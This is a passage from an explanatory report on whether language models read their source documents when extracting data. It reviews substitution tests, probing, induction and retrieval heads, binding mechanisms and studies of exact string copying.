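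Karamolegkou and colleagues used the gain to examine mistakes in models' transcriptions of Ancient Greek books, computing the probability of each token with and without the page image. For olmOCR-2-7B, mistakes that replaced a whole word with a different one had a median gain of 0.17, against 1.40 for errors in accents and similar marks. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the whole-word mistakes had the higher median, 1.97 against 1.30. Comparisons within the same page gave a smaller difference for olmOCR (0.31), but in the same direction. Although a reader of the two transcripts could not distinguish these mistakes, olmOCR's wrong words would have been nearly as probable without the page, while Qwen's came from misreading it.

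The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and Karamolegkou and colleagues could apply it to only three of their five vision-language models. The calculation without the image also keeps the earlier part of the transcription. Once a model has written "Jonh", the letters "son" are easy to predict without the page, so their gain is small even if the model read the whole name. For a value of several tokens, the sum of the gains is therefore a better measure than the gain on the last token.

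### The substitution test

The substitution test applies the definition of extraction almost literally and needs only the model's outputs. The experimenter changes a figure in the document, such as the total from 1,010.00 to 7,316.40. Every copy of the figure has to change, and everything else, including the instructions, has to stay the same. If the model now outputs 7,316.40, the number came from the page, since nothing else would have led the model to it. Over many documents, the share of outputs that change to match is the rate at which the model follows the source.

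When the output doesn't match, what the model wrote instead is informative:

- 1,100.00 suggests that it added up the line items.
- 7,316.10 looks like a misreading.
- 1,010.00, the original figure, suggests that the experimenter missed a copy of it on the page or, for a published document, that the model had memorised it.

Earlier studies often reported a single number, the memorisation ratio, which is the share of examples in which a model keeps its original answer when the text contradicts it. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* argues that this number hides differences between entities and between contexts. The ratio also leaves out cases where the text agrees with the model's prior knowledge.

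An unusual value may be harder to process as well as less expected, so a good test also tries an ordinary value in its place. If a model reads "Wilson" correctly but turns "Wislon" into "Wilson", the prior is the likely cause. If it gets both wrong, the print may be too small. Karamolegkou and colleagues had trouble separating these explanations when they tested vision-language models on pages printed with scrambled letters. Errors rose sharply, which fits the idea that the models repair odd text, but the researchers note that the models might instead be more sensitive to unfamiliar sequences.

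### Why ordinary test sets hardly separate the views

Suppose a model follows the source 80% of the time and otherwise outputs the usual value, which is right in 95% of documents. Its overall accuracy is

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.99

or 99%. On the documents with an unusual value, the usual answer is always wrong, so its accuracy there is 80%. In a test set of 1,000 documents, 50 have an unusual value and the model gets 10 of those wrong. It makes no other mistakes, and all ten wrong values look normal.

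| How often the model follows the source | Accuracy on all documents | Accuracy on unusual documents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 99% | 80% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 50% |
| 0% | 95% | 0% |

A perfect reader and a pure guesser are only five points apart in overall accuracy. One can estimate how often a model follows the source as (accuracy − 0.95) ÷ 0.05, but a few mistakes in the answer key could change the conclusion. An accuracy of 98.5% implies a rate of 70%, while 99.5% implies 90%. The model in this example also follows the source equally often in ordinary and unusual documents. The cipher experiments of McCoy and colleagues suggest that real models do worse when the right answer is improbable. If so, the true figure for unusual documents would be below 80%.

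The calculation applies to fields that have a usual value, such as a currency or a tax rate. Invoice numbers have no usual value, so a guesser would get almost all of them wrong, and any system that returns them correctly must be taking them from the page. Ordinary tests can therefore refute the claim that a model never uses its source, but they are poor at showing whether a model that uses its source also relies on the prior.

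Karamolegkou and colleagues found that the vision-language model LightOnOCR-1B and the conventional recogniser Kraken had the same median error rate on scans of Greek books, 4.1% of characters. On rendered pages with scrambled letters, the error rate rose by 12.6 percentage points for LightOnOCR and 2.8 for Kraken, a difference that the results on ordinary scans did not reveal.

Unusual documents may be rare in practice too. Augenstein found that the text systems actually retrieve rarely conflicts with a model's stored knowledge, and that artificial test sets exaggerate the importance of these conflicts. Their rarity explains why ordinary tests miss the problem, and it means that a model that does poorly on a substitution test may still make few errors a year. Whether those errors matter depends on the documents, since an accounts department, for example, might care more about unusual invoices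 than about all the others.

### What would count for each view

The three views make different predictions about the same experiments.

| Experiment or observation | Models only produce plausible text | Models read their input | It is a matter of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlikely value replaces the printed one | The output rarely changes to match | It nearly always matches, however unlikely the value | It usually matches, but less often where the prior is strong |
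| Gain from the source for values that are hard to guess | Near zero | High whenever the value is legible | High for clear print, lower for blurred or unfamiliar sources |
| Wrong values | Normal-looking and unrelated to the page | Misreadings, such as 4.32 for 2.32 | Both kinds, with more normal-looking ones where the source is hard to use |
| An empty purchase-order box | A number in the usual format | A blank | Usually a blank, with more inventions in fields that are rarely empty |
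| A change to the internal state that links a value to its field | No effect on the output | The output changes to the value that the new link implies | The output changes, but less readily against a strong prior |

The strict versions of the opposing views are easy to refute. A run of correctly extracted invoice numbers is enough to rule out pure guessing, and a model that consistently changed a legible "Jonhson" to "Johnson" would not be purely reading. The intermediate view is hard to refute, since almost any result is compatible with "some of each". Its supporters need to make a more specific claim, for instance that a model follows the source steadily less often as the prior probability of the printed value falls, and to say by how much for a given model and type of document.

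## What probes and interventions find inside the model

In a substitution test, researchers change the document and examine only the model's output. If they have the model's weights, they can also measure and alter its internal computation, which gives them the causal evidence that Pavlick asks for.

An LLM has a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens to this activation. Each layer has many heads, and each head computes its own weights for the earlier tokens. Researchers say that a head attends to the tokens with the largest weights. Feed-forward networks then transform each token's activation separately. When a model fills in the supplier field, the invoice can therefore affect the next token only through attention heads, so researchers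 have mostly studied those.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents which of the two companies on an invoice is the supplier. The researcher runs the model on several thousand invoices, saves the activation at each company name from one layer, and labels it "supplier" or "customer". The researcher then trains the probe on most of these examples and tests it on the rest, without changing the model. If the probe labels 97% of the test names correctly, the activations contain enough information to work out each company's role.

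But the probe may have learned much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can predict such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A simpler, linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the second. The first probe's score on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes, even though it is slightly higher.

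Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from successive points in a model's reasoning. A probe could have scored well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was, so the study also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same point in the reasoning.

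Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model and score it without using the model's own predictions. He cites an experiment in which a probe could read a property from the activations even though the property was useless for the task the model had learned.

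Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, does not always use the information a probe can read from its activations. They gave it descriptions of several characters, one after another. While the model processed the second description, its activations also contained the first character's traits, encoded in a different way, and a probe could read both characters' traits. Yet when asked whether anyone in the story was tall, the model used only the information stored at each character's own description. The copy of the first character's traits stored at the second description helped with other questions, such as who came after Alice. Similarly, a probe might find the supplier's name in the activations around an invoice total, even though the model takes the name from somewhere else when it fills in the field.

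### From probes to interventions

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), the best-known early attempt to settle such a question, describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could identify from its activations which squares were black, white or empty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that this was not enough, because the activations might have recorded only the moves, and a probe that had learned the rules during its own training could have computed the board from them. The Othello-GPT researchers therefore changed the activations to correspond to a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed too.

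Most of the evidence since then comes from two kinds of intervention. In an ablation, researchers disable a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they replace an activation with one saved from a run on a different input.

### Induction heads

The simplest known copying mechanism is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes in detail. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

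Suppose that the tokenizer splits "Jonhson" into "Jon", "h" and "son", and that the model has just written "Jon" in the supplier field. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. While the model processes the invoice, the earlier head adds to each token's activation a record of the token before it, so the activation at "h" shows that "Jon" preceded it. When the model reaches the "Jon" in its own output, the later head matches it to the record at "h", attends to that position and raises the probability of "h" as the next token. The same process then produces "son". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that one layer would not be enough, because "h" and the second "Jon" initially have no information in common.

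Induction heads work regardless of what the tokens mean or how common they are. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the stored record to a variable in a conventional program, which can hold any value. So in at least this case, a network trained on next-token prediction has learned something like an operation on symbols.

Ablations show that models depend on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled all the induction heads in three small models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. But the induction heads that researchers can identify are only part of the mechanism. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*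 (2026), five induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's improvement on the second occurrence of a random sequence, and other components nearby provided redundant copying mechanisms.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models also copy in a second way. Besides the heads that copy one token at a time, they identified concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and carry over the whole word. Disabling the concept heads in Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at copying verbatim. With the token heads disabled, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still copy lists of English words. With 32 token heads disabled, it began to paraphrase. Given "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it produced "I have reread my comments on his lines".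 Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient might read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used the same division to study pronouns and found that removing a small set of concept heads greatly reduced accuracy. The two routes suggest how a model could use an invoice and still change "Jonhson" to "Johnson" in a record. If a concept head carried over the name as a familiar word, the output would have the right name but not the invoice's spelling. This is a conjecture, but if it is correct, the model miscopied the name rather than guessing it without the invoice.

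### Retrieval heads

An induction head can continue a copy once the output contains its first token, but something else has to find the value first. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that do this. They inserted a sentence into a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. One inserted sentence said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. For each token of the answer, they checked whether a head attended most strongly to that token in the inserted sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies in this way.

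In every model Wu and colleagues tested, from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. They then disabled these retrieval heads, starting with the strongest. At first the models gave incomplete answers, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park. As the researchers disabled more heads, the models invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. With 50 retrieval heads disabled, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50% on the test. Disabling 50 random heads did much less harm.

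The effect also appeared in a task closer to extraction. Wu and colleagues asked a version of Mistral 7B questions about news articles too recent to have been in its training data. Disabling retrieval heads reduced F1 by up to 23.1%, but hardly affected general-knowledge questions that the model answered without written reasoning.

Removing these few heads comes close to turning a model that reads an invoice into one that guesses its contents. The altered model still writes fluently and can still use what it learned in training, but it has lost much of its access to the document. If the original model had only been producing plausible text, removing the heads should not have made such a difference to whether its answers followed the document.

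Later studies extend the result to newer models and to images. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) used inputs of about 8,000 tokens to identify retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts both text and images. On inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, disabling those heads cut accuracy to 9.1% for retrieving text and 0.0% for retrieving images. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found heads in Qwen and Gemma models that help produce the next relevant record when a model lists records in its reasoning.

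*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the original definition counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that support paraphrase or inference, and that heads identified this way in one kind of text transfer poorly to others. In extraction, the definition could miss the heads that matter when a model turns "Thursday" into a date.

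### How a model binds a value to its owner

Wu and colleagues found that some errors in unaltered models came from retrieval heads that were active but attended to the wrong passage. Besides copying text accurately, a model must connect each value to the entity and field it belongs to, which is called binding. Otherwise, it can copy a customer's name perfectly but return it as the supplier's.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, give the most detailed account of how models do this. One of their examples is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by the question "Who loves pie?" They describe three mechanisms that could lead a model to the bound word:

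- The positional mechanism represents the fact that "pie" is in the second pair, and returns the person in the second pair.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question as a key, and returns the word bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that starts at "Ann" and points back to "Ann". Attention copies the pointer forward to "pie". The question mentions "pie", so the model can pick up the pointer there and follow it to "Ann".

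The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with the lexical one. Information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Ann" cannot include anything about "pie", which comes after it. A search for the name labelled with "pie" would therefore find nothing. The lexical mechanism does work for the question "What does Ann love?", because the activation at "pie" can include Ann's name.

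In normal use, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the output cannot show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by patching. They used two prompts with four pairs each, so that the three mechanisms and the unaltered model would each lead to a different answer.

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
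| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the second prompt and saved the activation at the last token, from a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. They then ran the model on the original prompt, replacing the activation at the same place with the saved one. If the saved activation encodes a position, the second pair, the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original prompt. If it encodes a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If it encodes nothing relevant, the answer should still be "tea". "Jam" and "ale" are wrong for both prompts, so a model that gives either answer is using the altered binding.

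The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might have carried over the finished answer rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which did not appear in the original prompt. If the activation had contained the answer, the patched model would have answered "cod", but it did not. It did answer "cod" when they patched the next layer, after retrieval had begun.

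The models used all three mechanisms, in proportions that depended on where the pair was in the list. With 20 groups of words in the prompt, the positional mechanism controlled the output almost alone for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the position that the patch encoded, which suggests that the models represent the middle of a list only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise and accounted for many of the remaining answers. The pattern held on two tasks in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and on all ten of the study's tasks in two of those models.

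Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms select, and the w terms are weights. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is greatest for groups in the middle. Each bracket equals 1 for the selected group and 0 for all others. The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers under patching and compared its predicted probabilities with the model's actual ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.95, which the study reports as 95% agreement. A version that used only position, as earlier accounts of binding had proposed, scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every group the same probability.

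Neither the 20% nor the 95% is a rate of correct answers. The patch forces the mechanisms to disagree. When the researchers made two of them select the same group, the model consistently chose that group. In a related experiment, an unaltered model answered 98% of questions about the contents of boxes correctly. Blocking attention from the last token to the object named in the question in only six layers reduced its accuracy to 37%.

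Filling in a database record requires more than pairing names with foods, because a record has several fields for each entity. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that gave, for example, the city where each person was born and the city where they now live. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they found that the activations of the cities formed a grid, with the person along one axis and the type of fact along the other, like the table that someone might want to extract. Shifting an activation along the second axis made the model favour the value for a different type of fact, while similar shifts in random directions had little effect.

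Dai and colleagues also used sentences in which the chief executive was a woman and the nurse a man. Their probe identified the right person from the model's activations in 94% of these cases, compared with 95% when the text matched the stereotype. The model apparently represented what the text stated, although a probe alone can't show that the model would have based its answer on it.

Changing the internal link between a value and its field changes the output in the way the researchers predicted. This contradicts one prediction of the view that models only produce plausible text, which is that such a change would have no effect. But there is no particular reason to expect Ann to love pie, so the main experiments don't show how well binding works when a strong prior favours another answer.

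### What this predicts for long tables

An invoice with 20 line items resembles the list of 20 groups. If models bind the cells of a table as they bind names and foods, they should make more mistakes in the middle rows than at either end, and the wrong values should often come from a neighbouring row. Rows with distinctive labels, such as product codes, should cause fewer problems than rows that all say "Consulting", because the lexical mechanism needs a word that identifies the row. A quantity copied correctly from the wrong line would also be hard to catch, because anyone who searched the invoice for it would find it.

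Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested longer text, though not tables, by putting filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. The influence of the lexical mechanism declined, and positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, almost disappeared. They suggest this could help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long inputs.

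Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, tested tables directly, though without looking inside the models. They asked three small models to look up values in 256-cell tables written out in two ways. The usual row-by-row format gives the column names only once, at the top, so the model has to work out a value's column from its place in the row. On tables with 4 rows and 64 columns in this format, Qwen Coder 3B chose a value from the correct row 69.0% of the time but from the correct column only 4.0% of the time. When the researchers wrote the tables column by column, with each name next to its values, the problem reversed. On tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, the model chose a value from the correct column 77.0% of the time but from the correct row only 7.0% of the time.

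In both formats, the models lost whichever connection they could recover only by counting positions. That fits a positional mechanism that becomes imprecise in long lists. But Ma and colleagues do not identify a mechanism, and other mechanisms could produce the same errors.

Newer models can do much better, at least on easier tables. In *ExBind* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 63 of 120 table questions correctly, and all 57 errors were values from the right row but the wrong column. Qwen3-VL-4B, which is only slightly larger, answered all 120 correctly.

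### When facts and tables become text

Software usually has to convert structured data into lines of text before an LLM can use it. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it answers wrongly despite having the right facts in its prompt. They tested Llama-2-7B on 5,000 questions about films, supplying the necessary facts in lines such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". They also tested questions that required combining two facts, and 2,000 questions about tables.

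Li and colleagues took two measurements for each answer. The first was how far attention concentrated on the facts that directly linked the question to the correct answer, at the expense of the surrounding facts. The second was how similar the answer's activations were to those for the relevant facts, which they treat as a sign that the model had taken in the facts. They then divided the answers into four groups and counted the wrong answers in each.

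| Attention | Similarity to the facts | Wrong, one-fact questions | Wrong, two-fact questions | Wrong, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Spread out | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Spread out | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| Concentrated | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

Errors were always rarest when attention was spread out and similarity was high. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed results in the same direction. Li and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate when their feed-forward layers fail to retain the supplied facts and the models rely instead on knowledge stored in their parameters.

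The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. On two-fact questions, answers with high similarity and concentrated attention were wrong twice as often as answers with low similarity and attention spread out. On tables, the model was nearly always wrong, whatever its activations looked like. Li and colleagues also count every sufficiently wrong answer as a hallucination, including a real value from the wrong row, so the labels are not evidence that the model fell back on its memory. They acknowledge that they only observed correlations and did not intervene.

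The two measurements were weak predictors separately, but a classifier that combined them could pick the wrong answer from a pair of one right and one wrong about 83% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The measurements depend on knowing which facts lead to the correct answer, so a company extracting values from new documents, which doesn't know this in advance, can't use them to flag doubtful values.

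*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) describes the process more generally, based on 16 models. Early layers process the table broadly, middle layers pick out the cells relevant to the question, and late layers strengthen those cells' influence on the answer. This order resembles the steps of extraction, although the model repeats them for each token it writes.

### How far the findings reach

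Nearly all of this research uses open-weight models, because researchers cannot patch a model they can reach only through a company's website or programming interface. The largest model in the binding study had 72 billion parameters, and many of the experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion. Leading commercial models may bind values differently. Bogdan and Lindsey asked several models what Bob prepares, given the text "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model struggled with questions of this kind, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the newer models may have developed better binding mechanisms, but their only evidence is that the answers improved.

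The texts are also much tidier than real documents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues filled in sentence templates, and their results held when they varied the wording, but an invoice has abbreviations, merged cells and scanning errors. Dai and colleagues could identify their grid in real documents when the passages resembled the artificial ones they had trained the probe on. The prompt may also matter. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that an operation on one box in a list also affected the model's representation of other boxes, depending on their position. This effect largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples, as many extraction prompts do.

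Within these limits, the interventions show that models contain components that carry values from the source to the output. These components can also fail in unaltered models. Wu and colleagues found that such models sometimes invented an answer, and that in those cases the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which contained nothing useful. The same model can therefore copy the supplier's name from the invoice and, a few fields later, make up a purchase-order number.

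## Whether models can copy a string exactly

Copying is the simplest form of extraction, since it needs no arithmetic and no knowledge of what the string means. Models contain attention heads that copy, yet in 2026 two groups of researchers found that leading models often fail to reproduce strings of a few hundred characters. These failures support the critics if they happen because models tend to output likely text instead of the exact string, but otherwise they are weak evidence about whether a model uses its source.

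### Copying by position and by context

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two algorithms for copying. A position-based algorithm determines the position of the next character, such as the 40th, and fetches the character at that position in the source. A context-based algorithm, which works roughly like an induction head, searches the source for the last few characters it has written and writes whatever follows them there.

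Suppose a timesheet lists the hours worked on eight days as 8, 8, 8, 7, 8, 8, 8, 6. After writing 8, 8, 8, a context-based algorithm that uses the last three numbers finds two matches in the source, one followed by 7 and the other by 6. If it picks the later match, it writes 6 and stops, having skipped four days. If it picks the earlier match both times, it writes 7 twice and may loop. A position-based algorithm avoids this problem because the fourth number is 7 and the eighth is 6. Matching four numbers instead of three would help at the eighth day, but a longer repetition would cause the same problem.

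Most strings are easier to copy. In a random string of 300 lowercase letters, a given run of four letters has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing anywhere else, so the last four letters a model copied almost always identify its place in the string.

Copying by position is hard for a transformer because the distance back to the next token to copy changes with the length of the source. Most current LLMs use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. If three tokens separate the source from the copy, the next token to copy is n + 2 tokens behind the one just written, where n is the length of the source. That is 10 tokens for a source of 8 and 502 for a source of 500. Copying by matching the context works the same way at any length.

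### Binary strings and lists of numbers

Wen and colleagues tested five models in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one task, the models had to copy strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, made up of only two different symbols. To create many repeats, the researchers started with one symbol and repeatedly wrote the string, a random symbol and the string again, so that 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. They chose symbols that each model reads as single tokens, so uneven tokenization can't explain the copying errors.

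The other task was closer to extraction. The models received 200, 300, 400 or 500 simulated sensor readings, separated by commas, and had to return them as a Python list, which requires little more than adding brackets. The readings repeated every 2 to 10 values. All the models failed on a substantial share of the inputs in both tasks. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%.

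Wen and colleagues then tested whether repetition affects copying when length stays the same. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters until each string had 1,000 letters, and changed some of the letters at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus copied less accurately when more of the blocks remained intact.

These results come from models that did little reasoning before they answered. The researchers set Gemini's reasoning to low, switched it off for DeepSeek and Qwen, and asked the models for nothing except the copy. Companies have also released newer models since June.

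### What one layer cannot do

Wen and colleagues proved that no single-layer transformer can copy every binary string of up to five symbols if its position encoding is shift-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distance between tokens, as RoPE does. The proof relies on the fact that a single layer can learn to look back a fixed number of tokens, but the number needed for copying depends on the length of the string.

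A transformer with two layers can copy a string exactly. The first layer can record where each token is relative to fixed markers, such as the line break before the copy, and the second can use these records to find the matching token in the source. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy every binary string up to a maximum length that grows with the permitted size of its weights.

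The one-layer theorem does not explain the errors of GPT-5.5 and its rivals, which have far more than two layers. Wen and colleagues conclude that training leads models towards a mixture of the two algorithms. In a small two-layer model they trained to copy, some attention went to the markers around the string, as a position-based algorithm requires, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. On a string that the model copied wrongly, the last layer attended to the correct token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. The only evidence that the commercial models also mix the algorithms is that their errors fit this account.

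One proposed remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column instead of a single position. Each line break starts a new row. If the source fills one line and the copy the next, the token to copy is always one row up and one column to the right of the token just written. A single layer can learn this offset, which is the same for lines of any length.

Wen and colleagues pretrained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then trained them to copy strings of at most about 1,000 tokens. The largest model with 2D-RoPE correctly copied 92.0% of 4,000-token strings, while an otherwise identical model with ordinary RoPE copied none. The two models scored similarly on common-sense questions. 2D-RoPE depends on line breaks, although a variant learns the rows and columns instead. 2D-RoPE may also help less with extraction than with copying whole lines, since a name from the middle of one line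 can end up anywhere in a record.

### Long runs of one letter

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case, a string of one repeated letter. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copied strings of up to 3,000 random lowercase letters almost flawlessly, but they often failed on long runs of a single letter. Qwen3.5 wrote too many letters when asked to copy 300 b's and too few when asked to copy 300 i's.

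A run like this hides how far the copy has got. After 150 letters or 299, the last few tokens look the same, and the only difficult decision is when to stop. Attention is poor at counting them because it returns a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector however many there are. The count can affect the result only through other tokens, such as the marker where the copy begins. If a model attends equally to that marker and to k letters, the marker's weight is

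1 ÷ (k + 1)

which is 1/300 after 299 letters and 1/301 after 300. Rounded to two significant figures, both are 0.0033.

Guo and colleagues proved that rounding can make this problem impossible for some models whose only information about position is a bias on attention that stops changing beyond a certain distance. Once a run is long enough, another identical letter has no effect on the next prediction, so a model that copies the whole run keeps writing the letter. Making the model wider does not help. The theorem assumes a particular order of rounded additions. It covers models with no position encoding and those using some versions of the ALiBi method, but not those using RoPE. The overruns in commercial models look like the behaviour the theorem predicts, but they may have a different cause.

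Small models that the researchers trained from scratch show that the difficulty extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. The table gives the share of strings that each model copied perfectly, averaged over three training runs. The strings had a length just below 2,000, the longest used in training.

| Position encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
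| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| ALiBi (computed directly) | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| VO-rotation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VO-rotation, the design that Guo and colleagues recommend, makes the result of attention depend on how far away the selected token is. In their model, four attention heads recorded each token's distance from a marker as the remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The 299th letter has remainders 4, 5, 2 and 0, and the 300th has 0, 6, 3 and 1. No two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 share all four remainders. The trained models copied random strings almost perfectly up to a length of 5,000, but their accuracy at 5,008 was 0.35%. The sudden drop around 5,005 is good evidence that they were copying by position.

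### Losing the place and preferring plausible text

These errors differ from those in the cipher tests, where models did worse when the right answer was improbable. Models copy random strings of 300 letters well, even though any particular one has a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁴²⁴. They do badly on 300 repetitions of the letter b, which are far more predictable except for where they end. The sensor readings were also predictable, because they followed an exact cycle. A model that preferred expected values would have got almost every reading right after the first cycle, but could still have written too many or too few.

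Near-perfect copying of random strings is therefore strong evidence against the view that models output only likely sequences, for the same reason that correct invoice numbers are. It is compatible with McCoy and colleagues' weaker claim, since their account predicts that the prior matters little when the source makes the answer clear.

Losing the place in the string does not explain every failure. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of 250 one-letter strings, so it could not have lost its place while copying them. In the test with altered blocks, a model could also have failed by writing the letter that fit the pattern instead of the altered one.

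Models make both kinds of error when copying from ordinary documents. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to copy clauses from contracts, passages from scientific articles, code and random keys. Some copies continued past the end of the requested passage. In others, the model replaced a token in the middle with a plausible but wrong one, as when "Jonhson" becomes "Johnson".

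Zhang and colleagues measured how much higher Qwen3-8B scored the correct source token than its strongest competitor. The margin was usually large when the model copied correctly. The model tended to substitute a wrong token where the correct one scored slightly lower than a competitor, and to copy past the end of the passage where the next source token still scored slightly higher. Their program, CopyGen, adjusts the scores in these close cases and controls where copying starts and stops. It raised the share of exact copies by about 35% relative to the original models, without changing their weights.

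### DNA probes

Extracting DNA probes from articles is a practical task that resembles copying random letters. Probes are short strands that biologists use to detect a particular genetic sequence. Articles print them as strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and one wrong letter makes a different probe. *Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM* (Serdiukov, Dragvelis and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on an artificial article that contained 100 probes.

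Most of the wrong sequences were distorted versions of real ones, with letters replaced or missing. Sequences unlike any in the article were comparatively rare. All the models had trouble with shorthand for repeated blocks, such as (NNN)x, which they often misread or wrote out in full. They also tended to ignore or alter sequences in lowercase. This seems to come more from a tendency to produce the usual uppercase form than from losing track of the position in the string, although the study did not test the cause.

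Serdiukov and colleagues then built an extraction system that checked each sequence for permitted characters and required at least 90% of it to be verifiable in the article. Only 208 of about 1,500 extracted sequences passed all the checks. The researchers infer that models produce either correct sequences or nonsense, which conflicts with their finding that most errors were near misses. They also report that searching the article for the sequence closest to a rejected one could raise the success rate to about 82%. The near-miss account is more convincing, because this search would work only if the rejected sequences resembled the real ones.

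Some of these errors may not come from the model's copying. The articles were PDFs, and converting them to text with a tool that preserved their layout improved the reliability of extraction more than any other setting. A 20-letter probe with one wrong letter might pass a 90% threshold, so a laboratory would still need an exact comparison with the source.

### Copying by pointer

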